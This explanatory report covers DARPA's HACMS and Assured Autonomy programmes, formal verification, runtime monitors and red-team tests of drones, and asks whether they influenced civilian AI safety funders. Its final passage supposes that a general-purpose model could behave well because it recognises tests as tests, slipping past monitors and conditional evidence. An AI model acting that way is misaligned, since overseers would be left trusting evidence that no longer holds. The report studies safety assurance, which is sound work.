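# Defence assured-autonomy and trustworthy-AI programmes and their influence on public funding for AI safety

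## Safety assurance and the agencies that fund it

Assured autonomy is engineering research that aims to show, with evidence, that machines will behave safely without close human control. One of its main funders is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department's high-risk research agency. From 2012, DARPA paid engineers to work on the safety of drones, aircraft and vehicles, first with conventional software and later with software that learns from data. Civilian bodies, including the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), later began to fund AI safety research, and some of them favoured the same disciplines. DARPA's example may explain that choice, but it may also explain very little, since the disciplines are older than the programmes and many people knew about them.

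### Assurance and the assurance case

Assurance means justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave safely and correctly. Engineers cannot test a car's brakes at every combination of speed, wet road and worn part, for example, so they rely on sound design and a limited set of well-chosen tests. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, define a split brake system as two or more subsystems under a single control, designed so that a leak or an electrical fault in one leaves the others working. The 1995 passenger-car rule from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, covered stops with the engine off, a failed antilock function, a failed hydraulic circuit and a loss of power assistance.

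An assurance case is a structured argument linking a claim about a system to the evidence for it. When the claim is about safety, it is usually called a safety case. For a car's brakes, the main claim might be that the car will stop within a required distance even after any single brake failure. An engineer splits this into narrower claims, such as that a leak in one circuit leaves the other at full pressure, until a test result or a code review can settle each one. Regulators including the US Food and Drug Administration promote the method, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). The argument holds only for the conditions it assumes, so a case for brakes on dry tarmac offers little assurance about braking on ice. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a workshop series supported by NSF, includes this limitation among its main findings.

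Many modern brakes are also cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical things. With brake-by-wire, the pedal sends an electrical signal and a computer sets the braking force. According to Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, a DARPA briefing for would-be bidders, engineers can provide safety assurance for brake-by-wire when a driver presses the pedal, but not for a car that brakes by itself to avoid collisions, because there a camera feeds a trained neural network and the controller keeps adapting. DARPA calls such a part a learning-enabled component. Its behaviour comes from training on data and not from hand-written rules, so an inspector has no rules to review. It is also impractical to show that the car is safe through road driving alone. Neema cited an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that this would take 11 billion miles, 500 years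 and $6 billion.

### Three engineering traditions

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a physical system by measuring its state and correcting it continuously. Its practitioners work mostly in departments of electrical, mechanical and aerospace engineering, and they tend to describe safety as a region that the system must not leave. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the example of a car heading for a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour has not yet broken any rule, but it is certain to crash. The safe region therefore contains only the states from which the car can still stop. If the brakes can slow the car at a rate of at most *a*, a car at speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so at distance *d* from the wall it is safe only while *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. (The car two feet away would have to brake at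 about 167 times the force of gravity.)

To prove that the car never leaves the safe region, the engineer looks for a certificate, a mathematical object that is easier to check than to find. The function *h* = 2*ad* − *v*² works here because it is positive inside the region and zero on the edge. Under full braking, *d* shrinks at rate *v* while *v* falls at rate *a*. The two effects on *h* cancel, so *h* stays constant and a car that starts braking on the edge stops just at the wall. The search is much harder for an aircraft with dozens of changing quantities. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that methods that divide the possible states into a grid need computation that grows exponentially with the number of quantities. The guarantee also depends on the equations being accurate, and no longer holds if the tyres grip less well than the equations assume.

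Formal verification comes from computer science and mathematical logic. The engineer writes a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, and then proves mathematically that a model of the system, or its code, meets it. Unlike a test, which covers one run of the program, a proof covers every run that the model allows. For brake-by-wire, the specification might be that pressing the pedal always produces a braking command within ten milliseconds, whatever else the processor is doing. According to *Serving as a DARPA PM* (Fisher, 2021), the conventional wisdom a decade and a half ago was that such proofs worked only for toy problems. Fisher set up a DARPA programme, HACMS, to show otherwise. For components that learn, even writing the specification is difficult. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, for example. Topcu and colleagues call the lack of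 clear, usable requirements a significant bottleneck. When engineers cannot produce a proof, they often turn to falsification, an automated search, usually in simulation, for conditions under which the system breaks its specification. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a proof.

Engineers who use runtime assurance accept that some controllers will never be proved safe. They let the unproved controller run while a monitor checks the system and switches to a trusted fallback when danger is close. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic collision-avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unproved controller was the pilot,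 but the method works the same way for a neural network. Engineers need to verify only the monitor and the fallback, and do not have to repeat that work when someone retrains the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues trace the approach to decades of research in control theory, computer science, and electrical, mechanical and aerospace engineering. The method requires a safe fallback action, such as a jet climbing or a car stopping, and it is less clear what that action would be for a chatbot halfway through an answer.

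### How machine-learning researchers gather evidence

Researchers who study machine-learning safety, mostly in computer science departments and AI companies, usually start from the model rather than from a specification. They train it towards behaviour that people prefer, for example by rewarding answers that human raters like. They evaluate it on large sets of test cases or try to make it misbehave. Some inspect its internal computations to find what causes a given behaviour. These methods produce empirical evidence. An evaluation gives a failure rate on the cases tried, a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and inspection suggests a mechanism that researchers can check by altering the model.

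If a system completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and the trials resemble real use, one can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about one in a thousand. Commercial aviation limits its worst failures to about one in a billion flight hours. Showing that with the same confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure.

David Dalrymple, who designed ARIA's AI safety programme, made the objection more sharply in an email quoted in TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). He wrote that the big AI companies' approaches "rely on finite samples" and guarantee nothing about behaviour after deployment. He was launching a rival approach at the time, and the contrast is less clear-cut than he suggested. Assurance engineers also count test results as evidence, and their proofs hold only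 where the model matches the world. Their contribution is to state the claim and its conditions explicitly, which is far easier for a brake than for a system that answers questions about anything.

### How DARPA and the grant agencies choose projects

DARPA runs no laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), it had a budget of about $3.5 billion and about 100 programme managers, and in 2020 companies carried out 62% of its research by value and universities 18%. The managers are temporary and come from universities, companies and elsewhere in government. Fisher recalls that their badges carry expiry dates and that nobody stays longer than six years. A new manager's first job is to invent a programme. The manager prepares answers to the eight questions of DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, including the limits of current practice,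 the cost, and the mid-term and final "exams" that will show success. The manager then pitches the programme to the agency's leaders, which in Fisher's day meant thirty minutes of presentation and thirty of questions.

If the leaders agree, the manager publishes a call for proposals and usually holds an event for potential bidders. DARPA issued the call for *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), for instance, on 10 August, with proposals due on 1 November. It offered contracts and similar agreements but no grants. A committee of government experts helps the manager choose among the bids, and outside peer review is optional.

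DARPA often divides a programme into technical areas, each with its own funding. Neema's 2017 briefing had four, covering design tools, monitors, assurance cases, and the vehicles on which the other teams would test their work. He expected to make several awards in each area and barred the vehicle teams from working in the other three. Teams competed for places but then had to cooperate, since one group's tools supplied evidence for another's arguments. There were three phases, each ending in a demonstration against progressively harder targets. In Neema's example, the extra computing load from monitoring had to fall from 50% in the first phase to 10% in the third. A manager can stop a project that misses its milestones and move the money elsewhere.

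All this means that one person's training and acquaintances matter a lot. According to the speaker list in ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021), Neema was also a professor of computer science, computer engineering and electrical engineering at Vanderbilt University. The Congressional Research Service notes a concern that DARPA may keep drawing on the same network of researchers because serving and former managers find the new managers.

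Researchers traditionally propose the ideas that NSF funds. A programme officer sends each proposal to outside experts for review. NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions* sets out the two criteria they use, which are intellectual merit and "broader impacts", meaning benefit to society. After the reviewers advise, the officer recommends to a division director whether to fund the proposal. NSF can still steer research by issuing calls on particular topics, and it may add criteria to those calls. If a defence programme had shaped NSF's choices, evidence might appear in the wording of such a call.

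NSF and DARPA now differ less in how they fund research. McKenzie (2026) reported in *FYI science policy briefs* that in December 2025 NSF cut its usual minimum of three outside reviewers to two reviewers, one of whom may sometimes be a member of staff. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026), writing as the agency's acting head, promised to tie more funding to milestones and to experiment with letting a single reviewer champion a proposal that a panel might reject. NSF made its first grants for safe learning-enabled systems in 2023, under the older rules.

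The UK government's policy statement *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021) describes an £800 million body built on DARPA's principles, with programme managers who serve three to five years, start and stop projects quickly, and can choose whether to use peer review. Unlike DARPA, ARIA has no defence customer, and Salisbury (2021), in *ARIA and defence*, doubted that the model would work as well without one. The policy statement shows where ARIA got its management structure, but not where its managers got their ideas about AI safety.

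### What would count as influence

Citations are the most direct evidence that one programme influenced another, especially when a funder names the earlier programme in a document that explains a decision. A comparison made at a launch is weaker evidence. When Dalrymple likened ARIA's programme to HACMS in 2024, he showed that he knew of HACMS and thought it a useful precedent, but he could have reached the same design without it.

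Borrowed definitions can be stronger evidence of influence, because a funder may copy them without acknowledgement. The programme page for DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* defines a learning-enabled component as one whose behaviour is driven by "background knowledge" that it acquires and updates through a "learning process". If that phrasing appeared in a civilian funding call, it would probably not be a coincidence. A shared name is weaker evidence. The NSF-supported workshops of 2019 and 2020 had the same name as DARPA's programme, but their report covers ethics, privacy and education, and the organisers wrote that no national research programme was "searching for answers".

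People carry ideas between agencies, so it matters whether a DARPA manager later advised or worked for a civilian funder, and whether researchers DARPA funded later won civilian grants. Both kinds of overlap could also arise without any influence from DARPA. Few laboratories can prove theorems about neural-network controllers, so any funder who wanted such proofs would end up funding some of the same ones. Overlap among grant-holders may still show that DARPA sustained a field long enough for others to fund it, which is a form of influence, though different from shaping what the later funder asked for.

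Similarity between two agencies' programmes does not by itself show that one influenced the other. Runtime assurance developed over decades in several departments, and two agencies that consulted the same professors could arrive at the same programme without either having read the other's documents. A similarity in an arbitrary detail is better evidence of influence than a shared request for something as general as mathematical proofs of safety. If both agencies ask for monitors that add less than 10% to a system's computing load, for example, one has probably read the other's documents.

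## HACMS: proving drone and helicopter software correct

DARPA launched High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) in 2012 to protect vehicles from hackers by proving parts of their software correct. DARPA's programme page, *High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems*, defines high assurance as "functionally correct and satisfying appropriate safety and security properties", but the teams worked mainly on security. Academic researchers had shown in 2011 that they could replace all the software in a car without touching it. In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), who each managed HACMS, argue that formal verification can rule out many of the programming errors behind such break-ins.

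They write that two pieces of verified software that predated the programme were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the work: the seL4 microkernel, from the Australian laboratory NICTA, and the CompCert compiler, from INRIA in France. According to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*, the aircraft part of HACMS was a US$18 million project lasting four and a half years. NICTA shared it with Boeing, the University of Minnesota, the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the formal-methods company Galois.

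### Keeping untrusted software away from flight control

The teams assumed that the hardware worked and that an attacker had all the source code and design documents but could not touch the vehicle. They tried their tools on a hobbyist quadcopter that every researcher could take apart. Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to the Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

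Both aircraft ended up with two computers. The flight computer keeps the aircraft stable, while the mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs extras such as the camera. Remote attackers have to get in through the mission computer, so the engineers installed seL4 there. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. It determines which memory each program can use and which other programs each one can send messages to.

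On the quadcopter, the engineers used seL4 to separate the command-handling code from an ordinary copy of Linux, which ran the camera software. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, the Linux side could communicate with the rest of the system only through a small trusted component that handled encryption. That component was also the only route to the flight computer and forwarded only authenticated commands. An attacker who took over the camera software could send false image data but could not command the motors.

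The engineers also rewrote much of the other software, and DARPA's case study *HACMS* puts the total rewritten at about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines. The engineers wrote the flight-control code in Ivory, a language that Galois designed to prevent programs from misusing memory. This rules out a large class of break-ins, but seL4's developers acknowledge that Ivory alone gives no high assurance of correct behaviour. For much of the rewritten code, the teams therefore had good reason to think that it would not crash or corrupt memory, but no proof that it flew the aircraft correctly.

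They did prove some properties of the quadcopter's software as a whole. It discards any malformed or unauthenticated message, and any valid message that reaches the aircraft eventually takes effect. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) describe a tool that generates an assurance case from the system's design. For example, the claim that the drone obeys only unmodified commands from the ground station splits into two claims, that the encryption is correct and that every command is decrypted before anything acts on it. When an engineer changes the design, the tool updates the case.

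In the last phase, the teams added a geofence, a form of runtime assurance in which a monitor overrides the other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. On Little Bird, the engineers proved the geofence code functionally correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering.

### What the seL4 proof covers

The seL4 developers began with a specification of what the kernel should do in response to each request. For example, the kernel should let one program stop another only if the first program holds the matching permission. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) then proved that the kernel's C code always follows the specification, a property called functional correctness. This rules out many common errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

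The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler correctly translated C into the machine code that processors run. The team later added a tool that automatically proves that the machine code matches the C, so nobody needs to trust the compiler on processors that the tool supports.

The team also proved that, under the specification, one program cannot change another's data (integrity) or learn about it (confidentiality) without permission. Because the code follows the specification, it enforces these security properties too, provided the permissions are set up correctly when the system starts. At the time of the Little Bird flights, the proof about start-up covered a precise model of the set-up program but not its actual code.

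seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists where faults could remain. The hardware has to work as specified, and devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof takes for granted about 340 lines of low-level assembly code on Arm processors, and it leaves out about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing, so a program might still learn a secret by measuring how long operations take. Nor does the proof show that the specification is what users want. The developers check that with ordinary tests.

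The seL4 developers report that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the kernel's roughly 10,000 verified lines since 2009, although small defects have turned up in every class of its unverified code. Outsiders found a similar pattern in CompCert, a verified C compiler. According to Fisher and colleagues, the programming-language researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various C compilers in 2011. The ones in CompCert were all in parts that its proof had assumed to be correct.

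Nobody proved either aircraft secure as a whole. The engineers argued informally from the kernel's theorems to the security of the vehicle. Little Bird's flight computer ran a commercial operating system, VxWorks, which had no formal proof. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

### The red-team tests

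DARPA had a red team of professional penetration testers attack the vehicles at the start and after each phase. The testers came from the research firm Draper and the security company AIS, according to Aviation Today (2016). They had the source code and design documents, and Fisher adds in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that they took part in design meetings.

The red team began with six weeks of unrestricted access to the original vehicles. It took control of the quadcopter from its operator in flight. DARPA recalls that Boeing's engineers were confident that Little Bird was immune, but Cofer and colleagues report that the red team compromised it within an hour.

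After the first phase, the red team spent six weeks trying to disrupt the rebuilt quadcopter remotely, and failed. After the second, they had six weeks with both aircraft and again could not break in. This time DARPA also gave them administrator access to the Linux partition, as if they had already taken over the camera software, but they could not get out of the partition. In one test, an attack they launched from inside it while the quadcopter was flying made the camera software useless but did not affect the flight.

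In February 2017, Little Bird flew a mission from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course and the safety pilot did not touch the controls. In its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the red team identified no memory corruption or breach of isolation in the verified components it assessed. Gernot Heiser (2021), a leader of the group that built seL4, reported that hackers at the DEF CON security conference in August 2021 also failed to defeat the quadcopter's defences.

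These results are impressive, since few real attackers would start with administrator access and all the source code, but it is harder to say how much of the improvement came from proof. The original quadcopter had no security, and its radio link was unencrypted, so a careful rewrite without proofs would probably have stopped some of the same attacks. The partition test is better evidence for proof, because the red team was already inside the mission computer and needed to find a flaw in seL4's isolation.

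HACMS also used a narrow concept of safety. The tests excluded hardware attacks, and the engineers accepted that they could not prevent radio jamming. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised operator may give any order, including one that crashes the aircraft. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) criticises the programme for not considering how seemingly harmless commands could make a drone fail.

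### The cost of proof

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of C, and its correctness proof has about 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of code. Fisher and colleagues report that the kernel took two person-years to design and write and another 11 to prove correct. The team spent nine more person-years improving its tools.

At the same rates, a million-line program would need 48 million lines of proof and 1,100 person-years of proving. But the ratio of proof to code varies a lot between projects. Fisher and colleagues' figures work out at about nine lines of proof per line of code for CertiKOS, another piece of operating-system software, and about 100 for RockSalt, a security checker for browsers.

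Even that range holds only if effort grows in proportion to size. Fisher and colleagues put the practical limit of the most demanding methods, in which an expert guides a proof assistant, at around 100,000 lines. But an experienced team works faster. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years and thinks it could repeat the work in less than 10. All these figures are historical, since the main proof dates from 2009.

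For critical software, proof looks less expensive when compared with the alternatives. microkerneldude's *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team, gives a cost of under $400 per line, excluding one-off spending on tools. A similar kernel without a proof had cost between a third and a half as much. Trustworthy Systems cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional high-level security certification, which gives less assurance. At $400 per line, a million lines would cost $400 million, which a company might accept for a fleet of aircraft but would be unlikely to accept for a video game.

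The HACMS teams limited the work of verification by proving only selected parts of the software. Little Bird's original mission software had 87,000 lines of code, and seL4 let the engineers leave parts of such a system unverified without putting the rest at risk. Boeing engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, so the method did not require every engineer to be an expert in formal methods.

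### Wider military use

Fisher credits HACMS with prompting a clause in the John McCain National Defense Authorization Act that directed the Defense Department to study the programme's methods. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* lists a series of successors that the agency funded. They include SafeDocs, which dealt with the software that reads incoming files, and TRACTOR, which aims to translate old C code into Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. Another, PROVERS, is meant to make proof tools usable in ordinary software development.

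The armed forces were slow to adopt the results. Albon (2025) reported in *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* that some of the tools had reached military programmes but adoption was limited. Fisher, by then director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, blamed a "learned helplessness" about software flaws. She said at a demonstration day that February that the department was spending billions of dollars on repairs after attacks.

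In June 2025 the Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper drone as the first weapon for a new DARPA scheme, the Resilient Software Systems Capstone. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) explains that testing a typical software upgrade on an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months, and that formal methods could let engineers do more of the checking earlier. Each project runs for about 24 months. DARPA was also working with the Army, the Navy and NASA on further projects. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* says that the projects will measure the cost, time and expertise that the tools require, so eight years after the Little Bird flight DARPA still wanted evidence on whether ordinary contractors could afford the method. It also planned smaller 18-month projects with red-team tests before and after the work, much as in HACMS.

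Work on seL4 continues, partly because engineers have to extend the proofs to each new type of processor and major feature. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, announced in June that it had verified a version for systems in which critical and less critical programs share a processor. The proof covers RISC-V processors, and PROVERS is funding its extension to Arm. In August the company completed the security proofs for the standard kernel on 64-bit Arm, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. British interest extends to AI safety, as ARIA cited HACMS in 2026.

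### No learned components

HACMS verified only code that people wrote or that tools generated from descriptions people wrote. None of it had learned its behaviour from data. Even the quadcopter's camera software, which ran in the unverified part of the system, only looked for objects of a specified colour.

An engineer could put a neural network in the camera's place, and seL4 would still prevent it from corrupting the flight software. That is enough if the aircraft can fly safely without the network. But if a car steers by its network's output, isolation does not make that output correct. The seL4 developers similarly expect their method to yield less when safety depends on the behaviour of large trusted components. No one can prove the network functionally correct without a specification for its output. A monitor like the geofence could still limit the damage if engineers can define the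 danger as clearly as a boundary on a map.

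## Assured Autonomy: how DARPA defined safety for machines that learn

DARPA launched Assured Autonomy in August 2017 to extend assurance to the learned components that HACMS had not covered. It said the programme built on recent breakthroughs in formal methods (DARPA, 2017). Under earlier safety standards, manufacturers mostly had to show that they had followed an approved process and that the product passed its tests. Sandeep Neema, the programme's manager, wanted tools that would produce evidence that a learning machine met explicit safety goals and update that evidence as the machine changed.

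### The case against relying on tests

The Pentagon had already concluded that it could not test autonomous systems in the usual way. Its May 2015 strategy, which Neema quoted to bidders, called testing every possible state and input an "unachievable goal". Young, one of the three chairs of the responsible working group, listed the strategy's five goals in *Autonomy Test & Evaluation Verification & Validation (ATEVV) Challenge Area* (2016): testable requirements, evidence gathered during design, evidence that accumulates from one stage of testing to the next, monitoring and recovery in operation, and reusable assurance arguments. Young reported that only 6–9% of the Pentagon's development work on autonomy went into new methods of testing and verification.

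DARPA's programme had separate technical areas for design evidence, monitoring and assurance arguments. Neema knew the strategy well enough to quote it, so it probably influenced him. According to Young, the British defence ministry's laboratory, Dstl, used the strategy as the baseline for its own engineering guidance in 2015. This is fairly direct evidence that American ideas about assurance influenced British ones, although both bodies belonged to defence ministries.

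The working group also looked at licensing autonomous systems much as human operators are licensed, task by task, based on their training and demonstrated competence. This approach is closer to how machine-learning researchers evaluate a model than to a proof. In the briefing, Young mentions one study of the idea and no plans for another.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, warned in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) that machines that learn from experience will change beyond what their initial verification covered. It wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life, and it wanted designers to establish trustworthiness before deployment and give operators a way to check it afterwards. DARPA cited the report when it launched Assured Autonomy, and the programme kept the report's division between design time and operation time.

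Neema's third argument relied on RAND's estimate of 11 billion miles of test driving. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that the car never fails during the test. If the chance of failure in any mile is *p*, the chance of *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, that chance must be no more than 5%, so *n* must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3 and, when *p* is small, the denominator is about −*p*, so the test needs about 3/*p* miles.

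American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that this would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the fleet's true death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, it would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is safer than they are. That would take the same 100 cars 518 years.

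These numbers depend heavily on counting deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead, because seat belts and airbags will still keep many crashes from being fatal when no human is driving. Reported crashes are far more common, at 190 per 100 million miles, so 3/*p* is only 1.6 million miles. A hundred cars could cover that in about a month of continuous driving. This is a good objection for ordinary cars, although driverless cars might have fewer but worse crashes. Counting crashes helps less with a machine that keeps learning, since the formula assumes that *p* stays the same throughout the test. Strictly, the count starts again whenever a software change could affect safety.

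DARPA argued that simulation, the obvious way to get more miles, offers very little confidence about rare and catastrophic events. Kalra and Paddock were more hopeful about simulation and mathematical modelling, but they doubted that any combination of methods could establish that cars were safe before they went on sale. They therefore also recommended pilot schemes and regulations that would change as evidence came in. DARPA, which is not a regulator, took up only the technical part of this advice.

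### Continual assurance

Neema's programme page defines continual assurance as assurance of a system's "safety and functional correctness". Engineers provide it provisionally at design time, then monitor, update and evaluate it in operation as the system and its surroundings change. The definition of a learning-enabled component, with its "background knowledge" and "learning process", is deliberately broad and covers image classifiers, controllers trained by trial and error, and programs that learn how a vehicle responds to its controls.

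The programme depended on what Neema called conditional evidence, in effect a result that holds only while certain assumptions do. His example of a possible test vehicle was an uncrewed ship that had to obey the international rules for avoiding collisions and, in later phases, trail another vessel that was trying to escape. Suppose engineers prove that the ship will always give way correctly as long as its classifier recognises other vessels at least a mile away. If they have tested the classifier only in clear weather, where it met that condition, their proof gives little assurance in fog.

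For the first technical area, design for assurance, Neema asked for ways to model learned components, prove properties of systems that contain them, and provoke unexpected behaviour in simulation. He also wanted tools that would automatically turn the assumptions behind a proof into monitors. The second area covered these monitors and learning methods that respect safety limits. Some monitors would enforce hard constraints, such as a minimum distance from other ships. Others would detect when incoming data no longer resembled the training data, for example when fog obscured the ship's camera images.

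The third area, dynamic assurance, turned the assurance case from a document into something a computer could evaluate while the ship was at sea. When a monitor detects fog, the evidence about the classifier no longer applies, so confidence in the claim about giving way should fall and the ship might slow down. Neema left bidders to devise formal rules for calculating that confidence and algorithms fast enough to apply them. The fourth area supplied the vehicles, simulators and unclassified test problems.

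This is a sensible design, but a monitor can check only the assumptions that somebody has identified. A detector of unfamiliar data also doesn't directly measure whether the classifier is wrong, since the classifier may be right about an unusual image and wrong about one that looks ordinary.

### The targets and the results

Neema gave bidders a set of illustrative targets and asked them to propose measures suited to their own methods.

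| Measure | Starting point | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that design methods can handle | 10 or more, with no learned components | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learned components in the system | None | 1–2, low complexity | 2–4, medium complexity | 4–6, high complexity |
| Extra computing load from monitoring | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in the assurance case | Not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
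| Physical trials, relative to the starting point | 10,000–100,000 trials | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A dimension here is a quantity needed to describe the system's state, such as a speed or an angle. If an engineer divides the range of each quantity into ten steps, a system with 20 dimensions has 10²⁰ combinations to check and one with 100 dimensions has 10¹⁰⁰. No computer could check that many in either case, so the teams needed methods that avoid checking every combination, such as proving properties of each component separately and then combining the results.

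The target for physical trials was at least as ambitious, a cut from 100,000 to 100 by the end of the programme. By the 3/*p* rule, 100,000 trials without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below 0.003%, while 100 show only that it is probably below 3%. Proofs, simulations and monitors would have to make up the difference, and all of them depend on models that might be wrong. The remaining trials would be more useful for finding errors in those models than for estimating a failure rate.

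It is unclear whether the programme met any of these targets. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes successful demonstrations on aircraft, land and underwater vehicles at the end of the first phase, but gives no figures for dimensions, computing load, conditional evidence or trials saved. Neema said at the time that important work remained before the technology could be used in the real world. The second phase was to deal with scale, a wider range of hazards and changes in the environment. The abstract of *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, from a later stage, lists a toolbox, workshops, publications and a competition for verifying neural networks, but gives no measurements.

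Researchers at Vanderbilt University reported that some of their monitors took about as long to run as the learned components they checked. This is only partial evidence about computing load, which also depends on how much of a vehicle's computing those components used. If they used 5%, the monitors would add another 5% and meet even the final target, but at 60% the monitors would miss the first target.

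The wider problem remained after the programme ended. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) still warns of "unknown performance in untested scenarios" when a system contains black-box AI components. By 2022 DARPA was seeking a different approach in a programme called ANSR, which combines machine learning with symbolic reasoning.

### Teams and money

Boeing, Northrop Grumman and the US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center led the evaluations. Boeing worked with the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace (formerly Rockwell Collins) and the contractor SGT on an aircraft that steers itself while taxiing. Collins Aerospace also worked with its own partners, Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute. They wrote a formal contract for each component, stating what it may assume and what it must guarantee, and verified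 the system from the contracts.

HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, worked on the Army's vehicle, a Polaris MRZR. HRL combined computer-checked proofs with a monitor that measured how far the vehicle's behaviour differed from the mathematical model. It also verified some properties of a learned program that sorts laser readings into ground and obstacles.

Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that had to inspect structures on the seabed without a map. Johnson, who worked on the project's verification, describes trying to prove that small changes in sonar data would not alter what a neural network identified. According to Galois' *Assured Learning*, the company worked with Purdue, Rice, Oregon State and the University of Texas at Austin on another team. This team planned to train networks using abstract interpretation,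 which calculates with whole ranges of inputs at once, to make the finished networks easier to prove correct.

Most of this is formal verification, control and avionics engineering applied to machine learning. The choice of disciplines predated 2017. Young's 2016 briefing describes a proposed Navy research topic that would combine control theory, robotics, machine learning and formal methods to assure learning systems.

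Many of the teams were not new either. Boeing, Galois, Minnesota and Collins had all worked on HACMS, and Darren Cofer of Collins worked on both programmes. Neema held a professorship at Vanderbilt. This fits the concern about DARPA's reliance on one network of researchers, but there was plenty of competition. HigherGov's *FA875018C0092* records 34 bids in the competition that HRL won in May 2018. HRL's contract was initially worth $9.96 million and covered design tools, monitoring and assurance cases. Its potential value later rose to $12.6 million, and its end date moved from May 2022 to September 2024.

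DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists spending on the whole programme of $15.7 million in the 2018 financial year and $17.5 million in 2019, and a request for $25.6 million in 2020. That request was less than 1% of DARPA's budget, but it was a lot of money for academic groups working on verifying neural networks.

### What the definition left out

DARPA's method starts after someone has specified what the machine must and must not do. In practice, the teams with the vehicles set the test problems, so a manufacturer or the Army largely decided what counted as safe. Neema's ship was a convenient example because rules for avoiding collisions already existed. An assurance case might show that the ship can trail another vessel without hitting it, but its commanders would still have to decide whether it should trail that vessel.

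Within these limits, the approach can find real faults. Cofer (2023) described a formal analysis of a neural network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The engineers could recognise this as a fault because they knew what a safe response would be.

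The Defense Science Board had taken a wider view of trust than Assured Autonomy, which dealt mainly with whether behaviour stayed within limits. The board wanted people and machines to understand each other's goals, and pointed to airliner accidents in the 1990s in which the crew was trying to land while the flight computer was trying to climb away. It also wanted machines to record the reasoning behind their decisions. DARPA funded work on explanations separately, through XAI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* observed that the board did not consider catastrophic failures in any depth.

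The NSF-supported workshops also had broader aims. The Computing Community Consortium's *Assured Autonomy Workshop Report* calls the goal of assured autonomy "human-centered". On that view, a vehicle could always stay within its safe region and still fail the people it is supposed to help.

DARPA's definition does not cover what a system intends. This hardly matters for a ship, since a collision does the same damage whatever the neural network was trying to achieve. It matters more for a general-purpose model that writes software or advises people, where a monitor may be unable to tell a harmful answer from a helpful one. Such a model might also behave well in tests because it has recognised them as tests. The conditional evidence would then rest on a false assumption, and a monitor that looks for unfamiliar data would not detect this, because the data could be familiar. General-purpose models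 barely existed in 2017, so DARPA had little reason to plan for them, but a later funder that borrowed its definition of safety would also leave out intent.

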